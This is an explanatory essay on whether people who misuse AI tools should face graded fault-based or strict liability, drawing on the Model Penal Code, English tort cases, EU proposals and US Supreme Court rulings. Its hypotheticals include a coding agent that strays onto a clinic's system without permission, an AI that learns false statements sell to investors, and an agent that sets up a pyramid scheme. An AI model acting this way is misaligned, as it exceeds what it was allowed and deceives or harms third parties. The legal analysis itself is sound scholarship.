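# Legal Liability for People Who Misuse AI Tools: Graded Fault or Strict Liability

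## What does it mean to grade liability for misusing an AI tool?

Companies build general-purpose AI tools, such as chatbots, image generators and coding agents, for many tasks, most of them lawful, but people also use them to do harm. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists fraud, harassment, computer hacking and abusive deepfake images among the examples so far. When someone causes harm with one of these tools, a court may have to decide whether to punish them and whether to make them pay for the damage.

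Lawmakers can grade liability so that both it and the penalty rise with the user's fault and the severity of the harm. A person who set out to wreck a computer system then faces a more serious charge than one who wrecked it through carelessness, and a person who did nothing wrong faces no charge. Under the alternative, strict liability, the user is liable for any harm their use of the tool caused, without proof of fault.

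Misuse of an AI tool usually involves a developer and a deployer as well as a user. The developer is the person or company that builds an AI model and decides how to train and release it. The deployer puts the model into a product or service for others, as a firm does when it sells a coding assistant that runs on another company's model. The user is the individual who gives the tool its instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer, and the Law Commission describes longer chains in which separate firms gather the training data, adapt the model to a special task and write the software around it. The AI system itself has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and any liability has to fall on a person or a company.

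Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, borrows a distinction between crimes with AI, in which a human uses the system as they might use a knife, and crimes by AI, in which a largely autonomous system causes the harm. Misuse by a user falls mainly in the first group, though it can be harder to classify when it involves an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps with little supervision.

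### Crimes and civil claims

One harmful act can lead to both a criminal case and a civil case. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor brings the charge, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money to compensate for the loss. Bill Bailey, who teaches law at the University of Washington, points out in UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks* that a civil defendant does not face jail unless someone violates a court order.

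The standard of proof also differs. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the claimant in an ordinary civil case need only show that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" in the US and the "balance of probabilities" in England). In *Addington v. Texas*, a US Supreme Court case about committing people to mental hospitals, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained the difference by who should bear the risk of a mistake. The two sides in a dispute over money share that risk roughly equally, but society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial because a wrong verdict can harm the defendant so much. Some US jurisdictions use a middle standard for civil claims of fraud, where the defendant's reputation is at stake as well as money.

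So if a jury thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a particular user launched an attack, it should find for the victim in a civil trial but acquit in a criminal one. Civil and criminal liability also have different purposes, so a good reason for making someone pay for damage is not necessarily a good reason for imprisoning them.

Most crimes require both an act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability and generative AI, explains that the act can include a failure to act, and that the mental element is the defendant's state of mind at the time. When a person uses an AI tool, the relevant state of mind is the person's. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and learns that false statements sell better. A court would have to ask what the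 company or its staff knew about the statements, regardless of what the system had learned.

Where a crime or a claim depends on a result, the prosecutor or claimant must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. Courts start with the "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. If a server would have failed that night whatever the user did, the user did not cause the failure. Passing this test is not enough, since almost any event has countless but-for causes. An unconnected later event may break the chain between conduct and harm. In many claims the harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a risk of that kind of harm.

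In negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if the risk was very small and nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can explain, after an enormous number of tests without any such accident. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but it is foreseeable enough that a machine moving around a home might hurt a child. They might still escape liability if they took every reasonable precaution, because they would then have breached no duty. Unpredictable AI tools will produce many harms that are foreseeable but nobody's fault, because their users can foresee that something may go wrong without being able to tell what.

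English civil law already applies a fault standard to users. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, set out the position in July 2026 for harms that nobody caused deliberately. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind that statement, summarises it: where no contract settles the matter, negligence is the main route to compensation, and a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

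### The fault ladder

Criminal law divides fault into more grades than careful and careless. The standard American list of these grades is in the *Model Penal Code* (1985). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures and later republished it with explanatory notes. The Code has no legal force, but *Default Culpability Requirements*, by the law lecturer Scott England, counts more than thirty states whose criminal codes show its influence. Section 2.02 of the Code replaced the jumble of terms judges had used, such as "maliciously", "wilfully" and "feloniously", with four terms.

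A person acts purposely when their "conscious object" is to cause the result. A person acts knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. Someone who burns down a warehouse for the insurance, sure that the night guard inside will die, kills him knowingly even if she would be glad to see him escape. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

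Recklessness therefore differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk, and which one applies can depend on whether a user read a warning or clicked past it. Under both standards, running or overlooking the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Criminal negligence under the Code thus takes more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. Whether a risk is justifiable also depends on why the person ran it. Unlike a prankster, a security tester working for a hospital may have good reason to put some strain on the hospital's system.

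Proof of a higher level of fault always satisfies the requirement for a lower one, so a defendant charged with recklessness cannot avoid conviction by showing that he acted on purpose. If a statute doesn't specify a mental element, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness. Legislators who want to punish negligence must say so in the statute.

Strict liability requires none of the Code's four mental states. The drafters allowed it mainly for "violations", minor offences that do not count as crimes and cannot lead to prison. A legislature could also impose it plainly in a statute outside the Code, but the offence would then be treated as a violation unless a later statute provided otherwise. New Hampshire adopted much the same division in the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours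 but not for violations. Scott England found, however, that most states influenced by the Code never enacted a default rule like the Code's own, and that when a statute specifies no mental state, courts often take this as permission to impose strict liability.

### Strictness one element at a time

The Code assigns a mental state to each element of a crime, meaning each fact that makes it up. Legislatures can require fault for some elements and impose strict liability for others.

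Scott England illustrates this with an offence of damaging another person's property. Under the Code's default rule, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was at least reckless about both causing the damage and whether the property belonged to someone else. A man who deliberately smashes a fence that he reasonably believes is his own is therefore not guilty. If the ownership element were strict, he would be guilty for the same act and state of mind. Similarly, if the victim's status is a strict element of an aggravated offence of injuring a police officer, an attacker who reasonably believed the officer was a civilian is still guilty of the aggravated offence.

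An offence aimed at AI misuse would have several elements of this kind, so a user learns little from hearing it called "strict" or "fault-based" unless the element is specified. Suppose a legislature made it a crime to use an AI tool to damage a computer system without the owner's permission, at a cost of more than $5,000. It could require that the user knew permission was missing and was reckless about the damage, but require no mental state for the amount. A user who could prove he expected to cost the owner only $500 would have no defence on that ground. The main US computer-crime statute similarly sets different mental requirements for different elements.

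When the grade of an offence depends on the defendant's state of mind, the Code sets it by the lowest level of fault proved for any material element, including the absence of a justification. In an example from its notes, a person who kills on purpose, negligently believing that this is the only way to save his own life, is graded as a negligent killer.

### Fault and harm as two scales

Legislatures grade offences by harm as well as fault. A US federal regulation on criminal mischief, the crime of damaging or endangering other people's property, uses both. Under the text reproduced in LegalFix's *Criminal mischief*, a person who purposely causes a $200 loss commits a misdemeanour, while someone who causes the same loss recklessly commits only a petty misdemeanour. If the loss is $20, both commit only a violation.

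Legislatures choose the thresholds, which vary a good deal. New Jersey treats purposely or knowingly causing a loss of $2,000 or more as a third-degree crime, according to Justia's *Criminal mischief* (2024). The Pennsylvania General Assembly reserved its third-degree felony for intentional losses above $5,000 or serious interruptions of certain public services. New Jersey's clause also treats purpose and knowledge alike, so a graded rule need not set a different penalty for each level of fault.

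In a civil claim for compensation, fault determines whether the defendant pays, and the size of the loss determines how much. Someone who was careless for a moment can owe as much as someone who acted with malice, if they caused the same damage. Grading in the full sense, with consequences that rise step by step with blame, is therefore mostly a feature of criminal law.

### What "strict liability for any harmful use" would mean

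If strict liability were a criminal rule, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant used an AI tool, that a kind of harm named in the statute occurred, and that the use caused it. Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence would be irrelevant to guilt, and evidence of careful testing would be no defence unless the legislature added one. Causation would still set some limit on liability. Under the Model Penal Code, even a strict offence that depends on a result requires that result to be a "probable consequence" of the defendant's conduct, which the American Law Institute describes as minimal protection against limitless liability without fault.

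If the rule were a duty to pay, the victim would have to prove the same three facts on the lower civil standard. The user would then owe the full loss, however careful they had been. English law has a partial model in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. But a claimant must still prove a defect, and Whittaker notes that a pure software system probably falls outside the Act. A rule that made every user pay for every harm would go much further.

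Strict liability for "any harmful use" would cover lawful uses that go wrong. People who speak of strict liability for misuse may have a narrower rule in mind, which would exclude lawful uses by requiring proof that the user knew the use was unauthorised. Liability would be strict only for the resulting damage, so someone who knowingly broke into a system would be liable for all the consequences.

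### Five users and one clinic

For example, five people might, in separate incidents, each set a coding agent to probe a login page for weaknesses. In each incident, the agent floods a clinic's page with login attempts, and the clinic's booking system fails, at a cost of $200,000. None of the five has the clinic's permission.

Anna wanted the system to fail. Ben wanted something else, perhaps access to the patient accounts, but was practically certain the system would fail. Carol read a warning that repeated attempts could take a small site offline, and carried on. David never considered the risk, though a reasonable person would have. Emma had written permission to test a different system and took every reasonable precaution, but her agent moved from its target to the clinic's page.

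The five incidents cause the same loss and differ only in fault. The table shows how each rule would treat them, leaving particular statutes aside.

| User | State of mind about the failure | Graded crime | Strict crime | Fault-based duty to pay | Strict duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Purpose | Gravest offence | Guilty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ben | Knowledge | Gravest offence, or the next one down | Guilty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
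| Carol | Recklessness | Lesser offence | Guilty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| David | Negligence | Least offence, or none | Guilty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Emma | No fault | No offence | Guilty, if her use counts as the cause | Nothing | $200,000, if her use counts as the cause |

David's guilt is uncertain under a graded criminal rule. He is guilty only if the legislature chose to punish negligence for this kind of harm and, on the Code's definition, only if his oversight was a gross deviation from reasonable care. He may well have known that he didn't have permission to be on the clinic's page. Permission is a separate element from the failure, so he could be convicted on that knowledge under an offence that required no fault as to the damage. Emma would not be guilty of the same offence, because she reasonably believed that her agent was working on a system she had permission to test.

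Under the broad strict crime, all five are guilty of the same offence. A judge might still sentence Anna more heavily than Emma if the statute allowed it, but grading would then happen only at sentencing and at the judge's discretion. Emma's best argument at trial would be that she did not legally cause the failure at the clinic, because a careful test aimed elsewhere was unlikely to lead to it. How much that helped her would depend on how often such agents stray from their targets.

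The civil columns differ only in Emma's row. Anna, Ben, Carol and David owe the clinic $200,000 under either rule, although under strict liability the clinic would not have to prove what each of them did wrong. If Emma owes nothing, the clinic bears a loss it did nothing to cause, unless it can recover from the developer or the deployer. The Law Gazette reported that the public consultation on the UK statement drew questions about the same gap, in which harm follows a reasonable use of AI.

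## What is the case for strict liability?

Supporters of strict liability would make Emma pay for the clinic's loss even though she was careful. They can point to several areas of civil law in which careful people already pay for the harm they cause, and to a smaller group of crimes for which courts convict without proof of fault.

### Civil liability without fault

The leading English case on strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*. In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's coal mines nearby. Rylands was not at fault, but he had to pay for the damage. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned in 1866 that a person who brings something onto his land, knowing that it will do harm if it escapes, must keep it there "at his peril", since there would have been no harm without his act. The House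 of Lords upheld the decision in 1868.

English judges have since narrowed the rule. *Insurance between neighbours*, a study of liability for fire, explains that the harm must now be foreseeable, the use of the land must be extraordinary, and the rule does not cover personal injury. In *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2004), a pipe serving a block of flats leaked, and the water made an embankment collapse, leaving a gas main unsupported. The council did not have to pay for the repairs because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land.

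American courts ask whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". The American Law Institute sets out the test in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of civil law that many courts follow. The second edition (1977) gave judges six factors to weigh: the size of the risk, the severity of the likely harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity was, whether it suited the place, and whether its value to the community outweighed its dangers. The third edition, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The law school's notes also give the hypothetical example of a farmer who burns off his straw, where about one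 such fire in ten escapes despite all reasonable precautions.

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* sets different rules for keepers of dangerous species and keepers of other animals. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. Someone who keeps a tiger must therefore pay for the damage it does, whatever they knew about that particular tiger. The keeper of a dog or a horse must pay only if they knew of a trait that made the damage likely, or likely to be severe, and that trait is unusual for the species or appears only in particular circumstances. Keepers have a defence if the victim was wholly to blame or voluntarily accepted the risk.

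Finally, under vicarious liability, employers pay for the wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even employers who chose and supervised them carefully. The employer's liability is strict, but the employee must have committed a wrong. An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot commit a wrong, so a court could not hold Emma vicariously liable for her agent unless a legislature changed the agent's legal status.

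### Crimes without proof of fault

Criminal courts have dropped the requirement to prove fault mainly for "public-welfare offences", which protect the public from dangers such as contaminated food and mislabelled medicine. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged the defendants with selling opium and coca products without the official order form. They did not allege that the defendants knew the law covered these drugs, but the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution. Chief Justice Taft thought Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and decided that the danger mattered more.

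Two later cases applied this approach to company officers. Joseph Dotterweich ran a firm that bought medicines from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of its shipments were misbranded or adulterated, and in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, without proof that he knew about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found signs of rats in a warehouse belonging to a national supermarket chain, and the chain's president, John Park, was convicted and fined $250. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. An officer could still escape conviction if it had been impossible for him to prevent or correct it.

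The reasoning in these cases suits some AI businesses. A company that sells a system for calculating drug doses has entered a trade in which its mistakes can injure patients who cannot check the product, and its managers can test the system or withdraw it. Most users have far less control. Emma could not inspect the model behind her agent, and if she had no way to stop the agent from straying, she might have escaped liability even under the rule in *Park*. The penalties in these cases are also a poor guide to those a general AI offence might carry. Park paid a small fine, but the statute in *Balint* allowed up to five years in prison, and courts have since limited how far legislatures' silence about fault can support such sentences.

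### Paying an innocent victim

Emma chose to run the agent and expected to benefit from it, and the clinic did neither. If one of them has to lose $200,000, it seems fairer that Emma should.

This is a good reason for compensation, but it does not support punishment. Sending Emma to prison would not restore the clinic's bookings, and a fine would normally go to the state. The clinic's innocence also does not show that Emma in particular should pay, since the money could come from an insurer, a public fund or the company that built the agent. She may not have $200,000 anyway. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a court can extract no more from an AI company than the company has, and an individual user will usually have much less.

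For this reason, the most detailed official proposal for strict AI liability would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a European Parliament resolution with a draft regulation attached, asked the European Commission to make these operators strictly liable for the harm their systems caused. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Operators could not avoid liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would not be liable if the cause was *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, and they would owe less, or nothing, depending on how far the victim was to blame. Liability would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or other serious harm that led to a financial loss. If one operation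 of a system hurt several people and their claims exceeded the cap, each would receive less, so even this scheme would leave the victims of a large disaster partly unpaid.

The draft mainly targeted businesses. A "frontend operator" benefits from the system's operation and has some control over its risk, while a "backend operator" continuously shapes the technology and provides data and support. These are roughly the deployer and, in some cases, the developer. A user would be strictly liable only if they also counted as an operator of a listed high-risk system. Emma might well be a frontend operator, since she set the agent's task and stood to gain from it, but she would be strictly liable only if the list included coding agents.

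The European Parliament mostly left deliberate misuse to existing law. Someone who uses an AI system to hurt people is already at fault, so their victims have a claim, as the clinic does against Anna. Strict liability would do little for them beyond making their case easier to prove. But members saw a problem when the culprit had disappeared or had no money. In those cases, the draft would make the operator pay if an outsider had tampered with an AI system that was not on the high-risk list.

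The Commission proposed a fault-based directive in 2022 instead of the strict rule. A parliamentary research study urged that the directive include strict liability and cover general-purpose AI, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported in September 2024. The Commission later withdrew the proposal. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, this time with a single operator responsible for each.

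### When fault is hard to prove

The clinic may struggle to prove even that David was careless, because he worked alone and only he knows how closely he watched the agent. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a hunter who suspects hikers are nearby, shoots at a distant deer anyway and hits a hiker. A court may never learn that he had seen hikers earlier that day, so it may conclude that he was careful. Under strict liability, causation aside, the court would only have to determine how much harm he did.

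However, causation is still hard to prove when AI tools are involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never find out that AI was involved. Strict liability would not help the clinic discover whose agent had flooded its page, or show that the login attempts, rather than an old server, had crashed its booking system.

A court can also keep the fault requirement but make fault easier to prove. For AI systems outside the high-risk list, the European Parliament proposed that courts presume the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. If this rule applied to users, David would probably have to pay, because he could not show that he had supervised the agent. Emma could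 avoid paying if she had kept good records. Some careful users without records would pay for harm that was not their fault, but fewer careful users would pay than under strict liability.

In criminal law, difficulty of proof is a much weaker reason for dropping the fault requirement. The high standard of proof protects defendants from mistaken verdicts, and if prosecutors cannot tell Anna from Emma, a strict offence lets them convict both. In *Balint* the Court accepted that some innocent sellers might be punished for the sake of safer drugs. Accepting that risk for everyone who uses a chatbot is harder to defend, because the sellers had chosen to trade in a narrow class of dangerous goods.

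### Making people pay for the risks they choose

Mr Justice Blackburn's reason for holding Rylands liable also applies to Emma, because she created a risk for her own purposes and the clinic had no say in it. The European Parliament relied on the same principle when it compared the operator of an AI system with the owner of a car. Shavell argues on economic grounds that people who have to pay for all the harm they cause will consider how often to do something risky, as well as how carefully to do it. By contrast, a driver who is liable only for negligence has no legal reason to drive fewer miles.

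A duty to pay compensation can work as a price for an activity the law permits. A blasting company that pays for a neighbour's broken windows can go on blasting, and nobody has to think it did anything wrong. A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, so it makes little sense as the price of a permitted activity. If using an AI agent is worth its risks, a legislature has reason to make users pay for the harm it causes but no reason to treat them as criminals.

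Almost everything people do carries some risk, though, and nobody proposes strict liability for all of it. American courts would have to decide whether using an AI tool is abnormally dangerous, and at present they would almost certainly say no. Common activities generally don't count as abnormally dangerous. According to Shavell, the Restatement treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the community takes part in it, as with driving. Courts have also interpreted "common" quite broadly, sometimes including crop spraying, firework displays and the transport of hazardous substances. Asking a chatbot to write a letter or some code would surely be common. Setting an autonomous agent to probe computer systems is less common, so the outcome would depend heavily on how broadly a judge described the activity.

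Developers are in a different position, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building them could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous if, for example, AI systems became able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. But they note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and usually refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Deliberate misuse would raise a further difficulty, because the Restatement takes no position on whether strict liability applies when a third party causes the harm intentionally. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) explains that strict liability for dangerous activities does still apply when the third party's act was careless or reckless.

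Shavell argues that courts should not exempt an activity from strict liability because it is common. If blasting remains dangerous however carefully a company does it, and strict liability would make that company safer, the same holds no matter how many companies blast. When more people do something dangerous, there are more accidents to prevent, so he thinks commonness strengthens the case for strict liability. He surveyed a wide range of legal systems and found no other country with such an exemption. In 1930, for instance, France's highest court applied strict liability to a department store whose delivery truck had hit a girl, though driving was common. His reading of English law is more debatable. It fits a 1994 decision in which the House of Lords said that a tannery's storage of chemicals was not exempt merely because it was common in the industry, but in *Transco* Lord Bingham confined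 the *Rylands* rule to "extraordinary and unusual" uses of land.

The legal theorist George Fletcher defended the exemption by arguing that strict liability is appropriate only when one party imposes a risk on another without facing a similar risk in return. Drivers expose one another to much the same danger, so perhaps they have no complaint when a careful driver hits them. Shavell finds this argument unpersuasive. It would not protect Emma anyway, because the clinic's patients may use chatbots every day without exposing her to a risk comparable to the one her agent posed to them.

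Even if courts accepted Shavell's argument, they would still have to find that the activity was highly dangerous when done with care. He keeps this requirement because strict liability can prevent little further harm where careful people cause hardly any, as when they go for a walk. Most uses of general-purpose AI probably also cause little harm when done with care, but a few may be more like the farmer's fire. If one in ten well-supervised security agents damaged somebody else's system, there would be a serious argument for holding their users strictly liable. That argument would apply to a particular kind of agent and task, and would do little to justify strict liability for AI tools in general.

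The American rule also covers only physical harm. The clinic lost bookings and income, so it might recover nothing even if a court found Emma's activity abnormally dangerous. Most victims of AI-assisted fraud or fake images would be in the same position. A legislature could write a wider rule, but it would then have to consider what victims could do to protect themselves. A clinic, for example, can limit the number of login attempts its page accepts. Shavell thinks victims' precautions matter less when their lives are at stake than when only their property is. He assumes that careless victims would lose some or all of their compensation, and the Restatement likewise reduces their award.

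### When nobody is liable

Fault rules can leave nobody legally responsible for a harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this "responsibility gap" in criminal law, using AI agents that hire people through online job platforms. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired workers may not know they are part of one.

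Krook has five scenarios. In the other four, a user sets out to commit a crime, the user cannot be identified, several users give instructions together, or a team of agents does the work. He considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker in each scenario, which makes twenty outcomes. He counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. He does not identify the nine, and his tables contain eight plain entries of "no" and three of "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

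The figure of nine overstates the gap. Five of the entries belong to the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable under present law whatever anyone else did. More importantly, a party's lack of liability leaves a gap only if nobody else is liable for the harm. If one person in a crowd of ten steals a wallet, the other nine are not liable, but there is no gap because the thief is. Where Krook's user deliberately plans a robbery with an agent's help, the user is guilty, so the agent's immunity leaves no gap.

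A real gap exists only if all four parties in the same scenario escape criminal liability. This is possible in four of Krook's five scenarios but inevitable in none, because the hired worker's guilt always depends on what the worker knew. In the scenario with an unidentified user, the main obstacle is finding the culprit, and strict liability would not make that easier. A user who escapes conviction may still owe damages for negligence. If everyone involved was careful and innocent, as in Emma's case, somebody still has to bear the loss, but it is far from obvious that anyone has committed a crime.

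To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for the workers whom agents hire, where a risk is common knowledge. He also suggests strict offences for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole, by analogy with chemical manufacturers. The rule for users is less severe than it sounds, because a person who ignores a risk that everybody knows about is often negligent already. It would mainly affect people who knew of the risk, took sensible precautions and caused harm anyway. Emma would be in this group if it became common knowledge that coding agents wander from their targets.

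Krook takes the Animals Act as a possible model, with the user as the agent's "keeper". A user would be liable for an agent they knew to be dangerous, perhaps because it lacked safeguards or had behaved criminally before. This blends the Act's two rules. The keeper of a tiger is liable even without knowing that it is dangerous, while the keeper of a dog is liable only if they knew about its dangerous trait. A widely used AI tool looks more like a dog. Krook concedes that users would often avoid liability if agents misbehaved at random, which is when the liability gap is widest. The rule for dogs and horses is also notoriously hard to apply. Deka Chambers (2021) quotes one appeal judge who found it "oracular and opaque" and another who called its drafting "grotesque".

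The Act has a more basic limitation as a model for criminal law, because keepers liable under it pay damages and do not get a criminal record. Krook himself proposes an intent-based offence for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

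## Why is punishment usually tied to fault?

A court can order Emma to pay for the clinic's loss without finding that she did anything wrong, but if it convicts her, it declares her an offender and may also fine or imprison her. Philosophers and judges have offered several arguments for convicting and punishing only people at fault, and these arguments do not all protect the same people.

### Desert

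The argument from desert is that a conviction expresses blame, and the state should not blame people who have done nothing blameworthy. A parking charge and a fine may cost a driver the same amount, but only the fine expresses blame for what the driver did. It follows from the argument that if Emma took every reasonable precaution, the state should not convict her, however large the clinic's loss.

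*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a guilty mind as one that shows insufficient regard for the values the law protects. Anna, Ben and Carol all showed too little regard for the clinic, to different degrees, but Emma did not. On this view, people should not be punished more than they deserve, but desert need not be the reason for punishing them. A legislator who thinks the purpose of punishment is to prevent crime can therefore accept the argument without believing that courts must punish everyone who deserves it.

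A. P. Simester, who edited the essay collection *Appraising Strict Liability* (2005), argues that convicting a blameless person of a serious crime misrepresents them to the public. His objection applies only to crimes that carry a stigma. Another contributor, the legal philosopher John Gardner, points out that people can wrong others without being at fault. Someone who misses a promised meeting because a train broke down may owe an apology, or even the cost of a wasted journey, but hardly deserves to suffer for it. Gardner's point helps explain why Emma might owe the clinic money, but it does little to justify prosecuting her.

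### A fair chance to obey

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, made a different argument in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), one that does not depend on anyone's moral worth. Punishment is among the worst things a state can do to a person, and people can plan their lives around the criminal law only if they can avoid punishment by choosing to obey. So it is unfair to punish someone who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to do what the law required.

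A supporter of strict liability can reply that Emma chose to use an agent, but that reply is weaker for an everyday tool than for a trade in dangerous goods. Abbott and Sarch discuss Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online marketplace and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. People who send a program to shop at random on the darknet can expect it to buy something illegal. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys necessities for college dorms, learns from experience, and one day buys Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. If the owner could not have foreseen it either, the only sure way to avoid the crime was never to use the program. A strict offence covering all AI tools would put every user in that position.

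### Fair warning

People also need to know in advance what the law forbids. Los Angeles once made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court reversed a woman's conviction under this rule because prosecutors had not shown that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty to register.

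This argument is narrower than Hart's. A legislature could give users fair warning of a strict AI offence by writing it in plain words and publicising it widely. Emma might know the rule and still complain that she had no fair chance to obey it, because she couldn't tell that she was about to break it.

*Lambert* is also unusual. The Supreme Court has never held that the US Constitution forbids strict criminal liability in general. Alan Michaels, in Simester's collection, suggests that a legislature may make one element of a crime strict if it could constitutionally punish the rest of the conduct by itself. This test would explain most of the American cases. Breaking into a computer system is punishable by itself, so the damage it causes could be a strict element. A ban on asking a chatbot a question would probably violate freedom of speech, so asking the question probably could not be the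 punishable conduct that the test requires. But the test does not protect careful people when a legislature is free to ban the activity altogether.

### Proportion

A sentence should match the seriousness of the wrong, which depends partly on fault. If Anna is more at fault than Emma but both receive the same sentence for the same offence, the sentence is too light for Anna or too heavy for Emma. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law who also contributed to Simester's collection, thinks this argument explains what is wrong with strict liability better than the other arguments do.

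Proportion also protects people whom the argument from desert leaves out. Suppose a man knowingly logs into a clinic's system without permission, looks around, and by a freak accident wipes its records. He is not innocent, so he cannot object to every conviction, but he can object to a sentence based on the value of the records if he had no reason to expect that they were at risk. Jeremy Horder, another criminal lawyer, has defended the opposite view in some cases. He argues that a person who deliberately wrongs someone changes their own moral position and can fairly be held responsible for worse consequences than they expected. This seems most plausible when the consequence is of the same kind as the original wrong, as when a punch breaks a jaw, and less plausible when a login erases a database.

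A judge could give Emma a lighter sentence, unless a mandatory minimum prevented it, but she would still be convicted of the same crime as Anna.

### How American courts apply these ideas

Judges rarely strike down strict liability offences on these grounds. When a statute does not mention a state of mind, they presume that the legislature meant to require one unless they find evidence to the contrary.

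The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, went deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. He got no deer, so he loaded three tons of spent practice-bomb casings onto his truck in broad daylight and later sold them for $84. Prosecutors charged him with stealing and knowingly converting government property. He said he thought the casings, which lay rusting in heaps, were abandoned. The trial judge did not let his lawyer argue this to the jury, and sentenced Morissette to two months in prison or a $200 fine.

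The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that Morissette was guilty only if he knew the facts that made the taking wrongful, including that the casings still belonged to someone. Justice Jackson wrote that American courts had long agreed that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". He left *Balint*, the drug-sellers' case, in place for regulatory offences, but treated theft differently because it was an ancient crime with heavy penalties and lasting disgrace. State courts had always required intent for theft, and Congress had presumably adopted that requirement when it used the word "steal". Jackson also observed that removing the intent requirement would make convictions easier and leave juries with less to decide.

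U.S. criminal law usually requires that a defendant be aware of some wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court relied on that requirement in *Elonis v. United States* (2015). After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook, including lines about killing her, attacking a kindergarten and cutting an FBI agent's throat. He often added that the lyrics were fictitious. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as serious threats. The jury convicted him on four counts, and he was sentenced to three years and eight months. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, reversed the convictions because the "reasonable person" test, though normal in civil negligence claims, does not require the defendant to be aware of wrongdoing. The Court did not decide whether recklessness would have been enough.

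Roberts also explained that the presumption covers each element that separates innocent from wrongful conduct, and that courts read in only the mental element needed to protect innocent people. A court could therefore require proof that the user of an AI tool knew they lacked permission, without requiring proof of any mental state about the cost of the damage.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court settled that prosecutors in a threats case must prove the defendant was at least reckless about whether his messages were threatening. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied and repeatedly blocked him. She became frightened, stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. The Colorado courts had asked only how a reasonable person would understand the messages, so the Supreme Court vacated the judgment.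 According to LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024), the Court considered recklessness morally culpable because it involves a "deliberate decision to endanger another".

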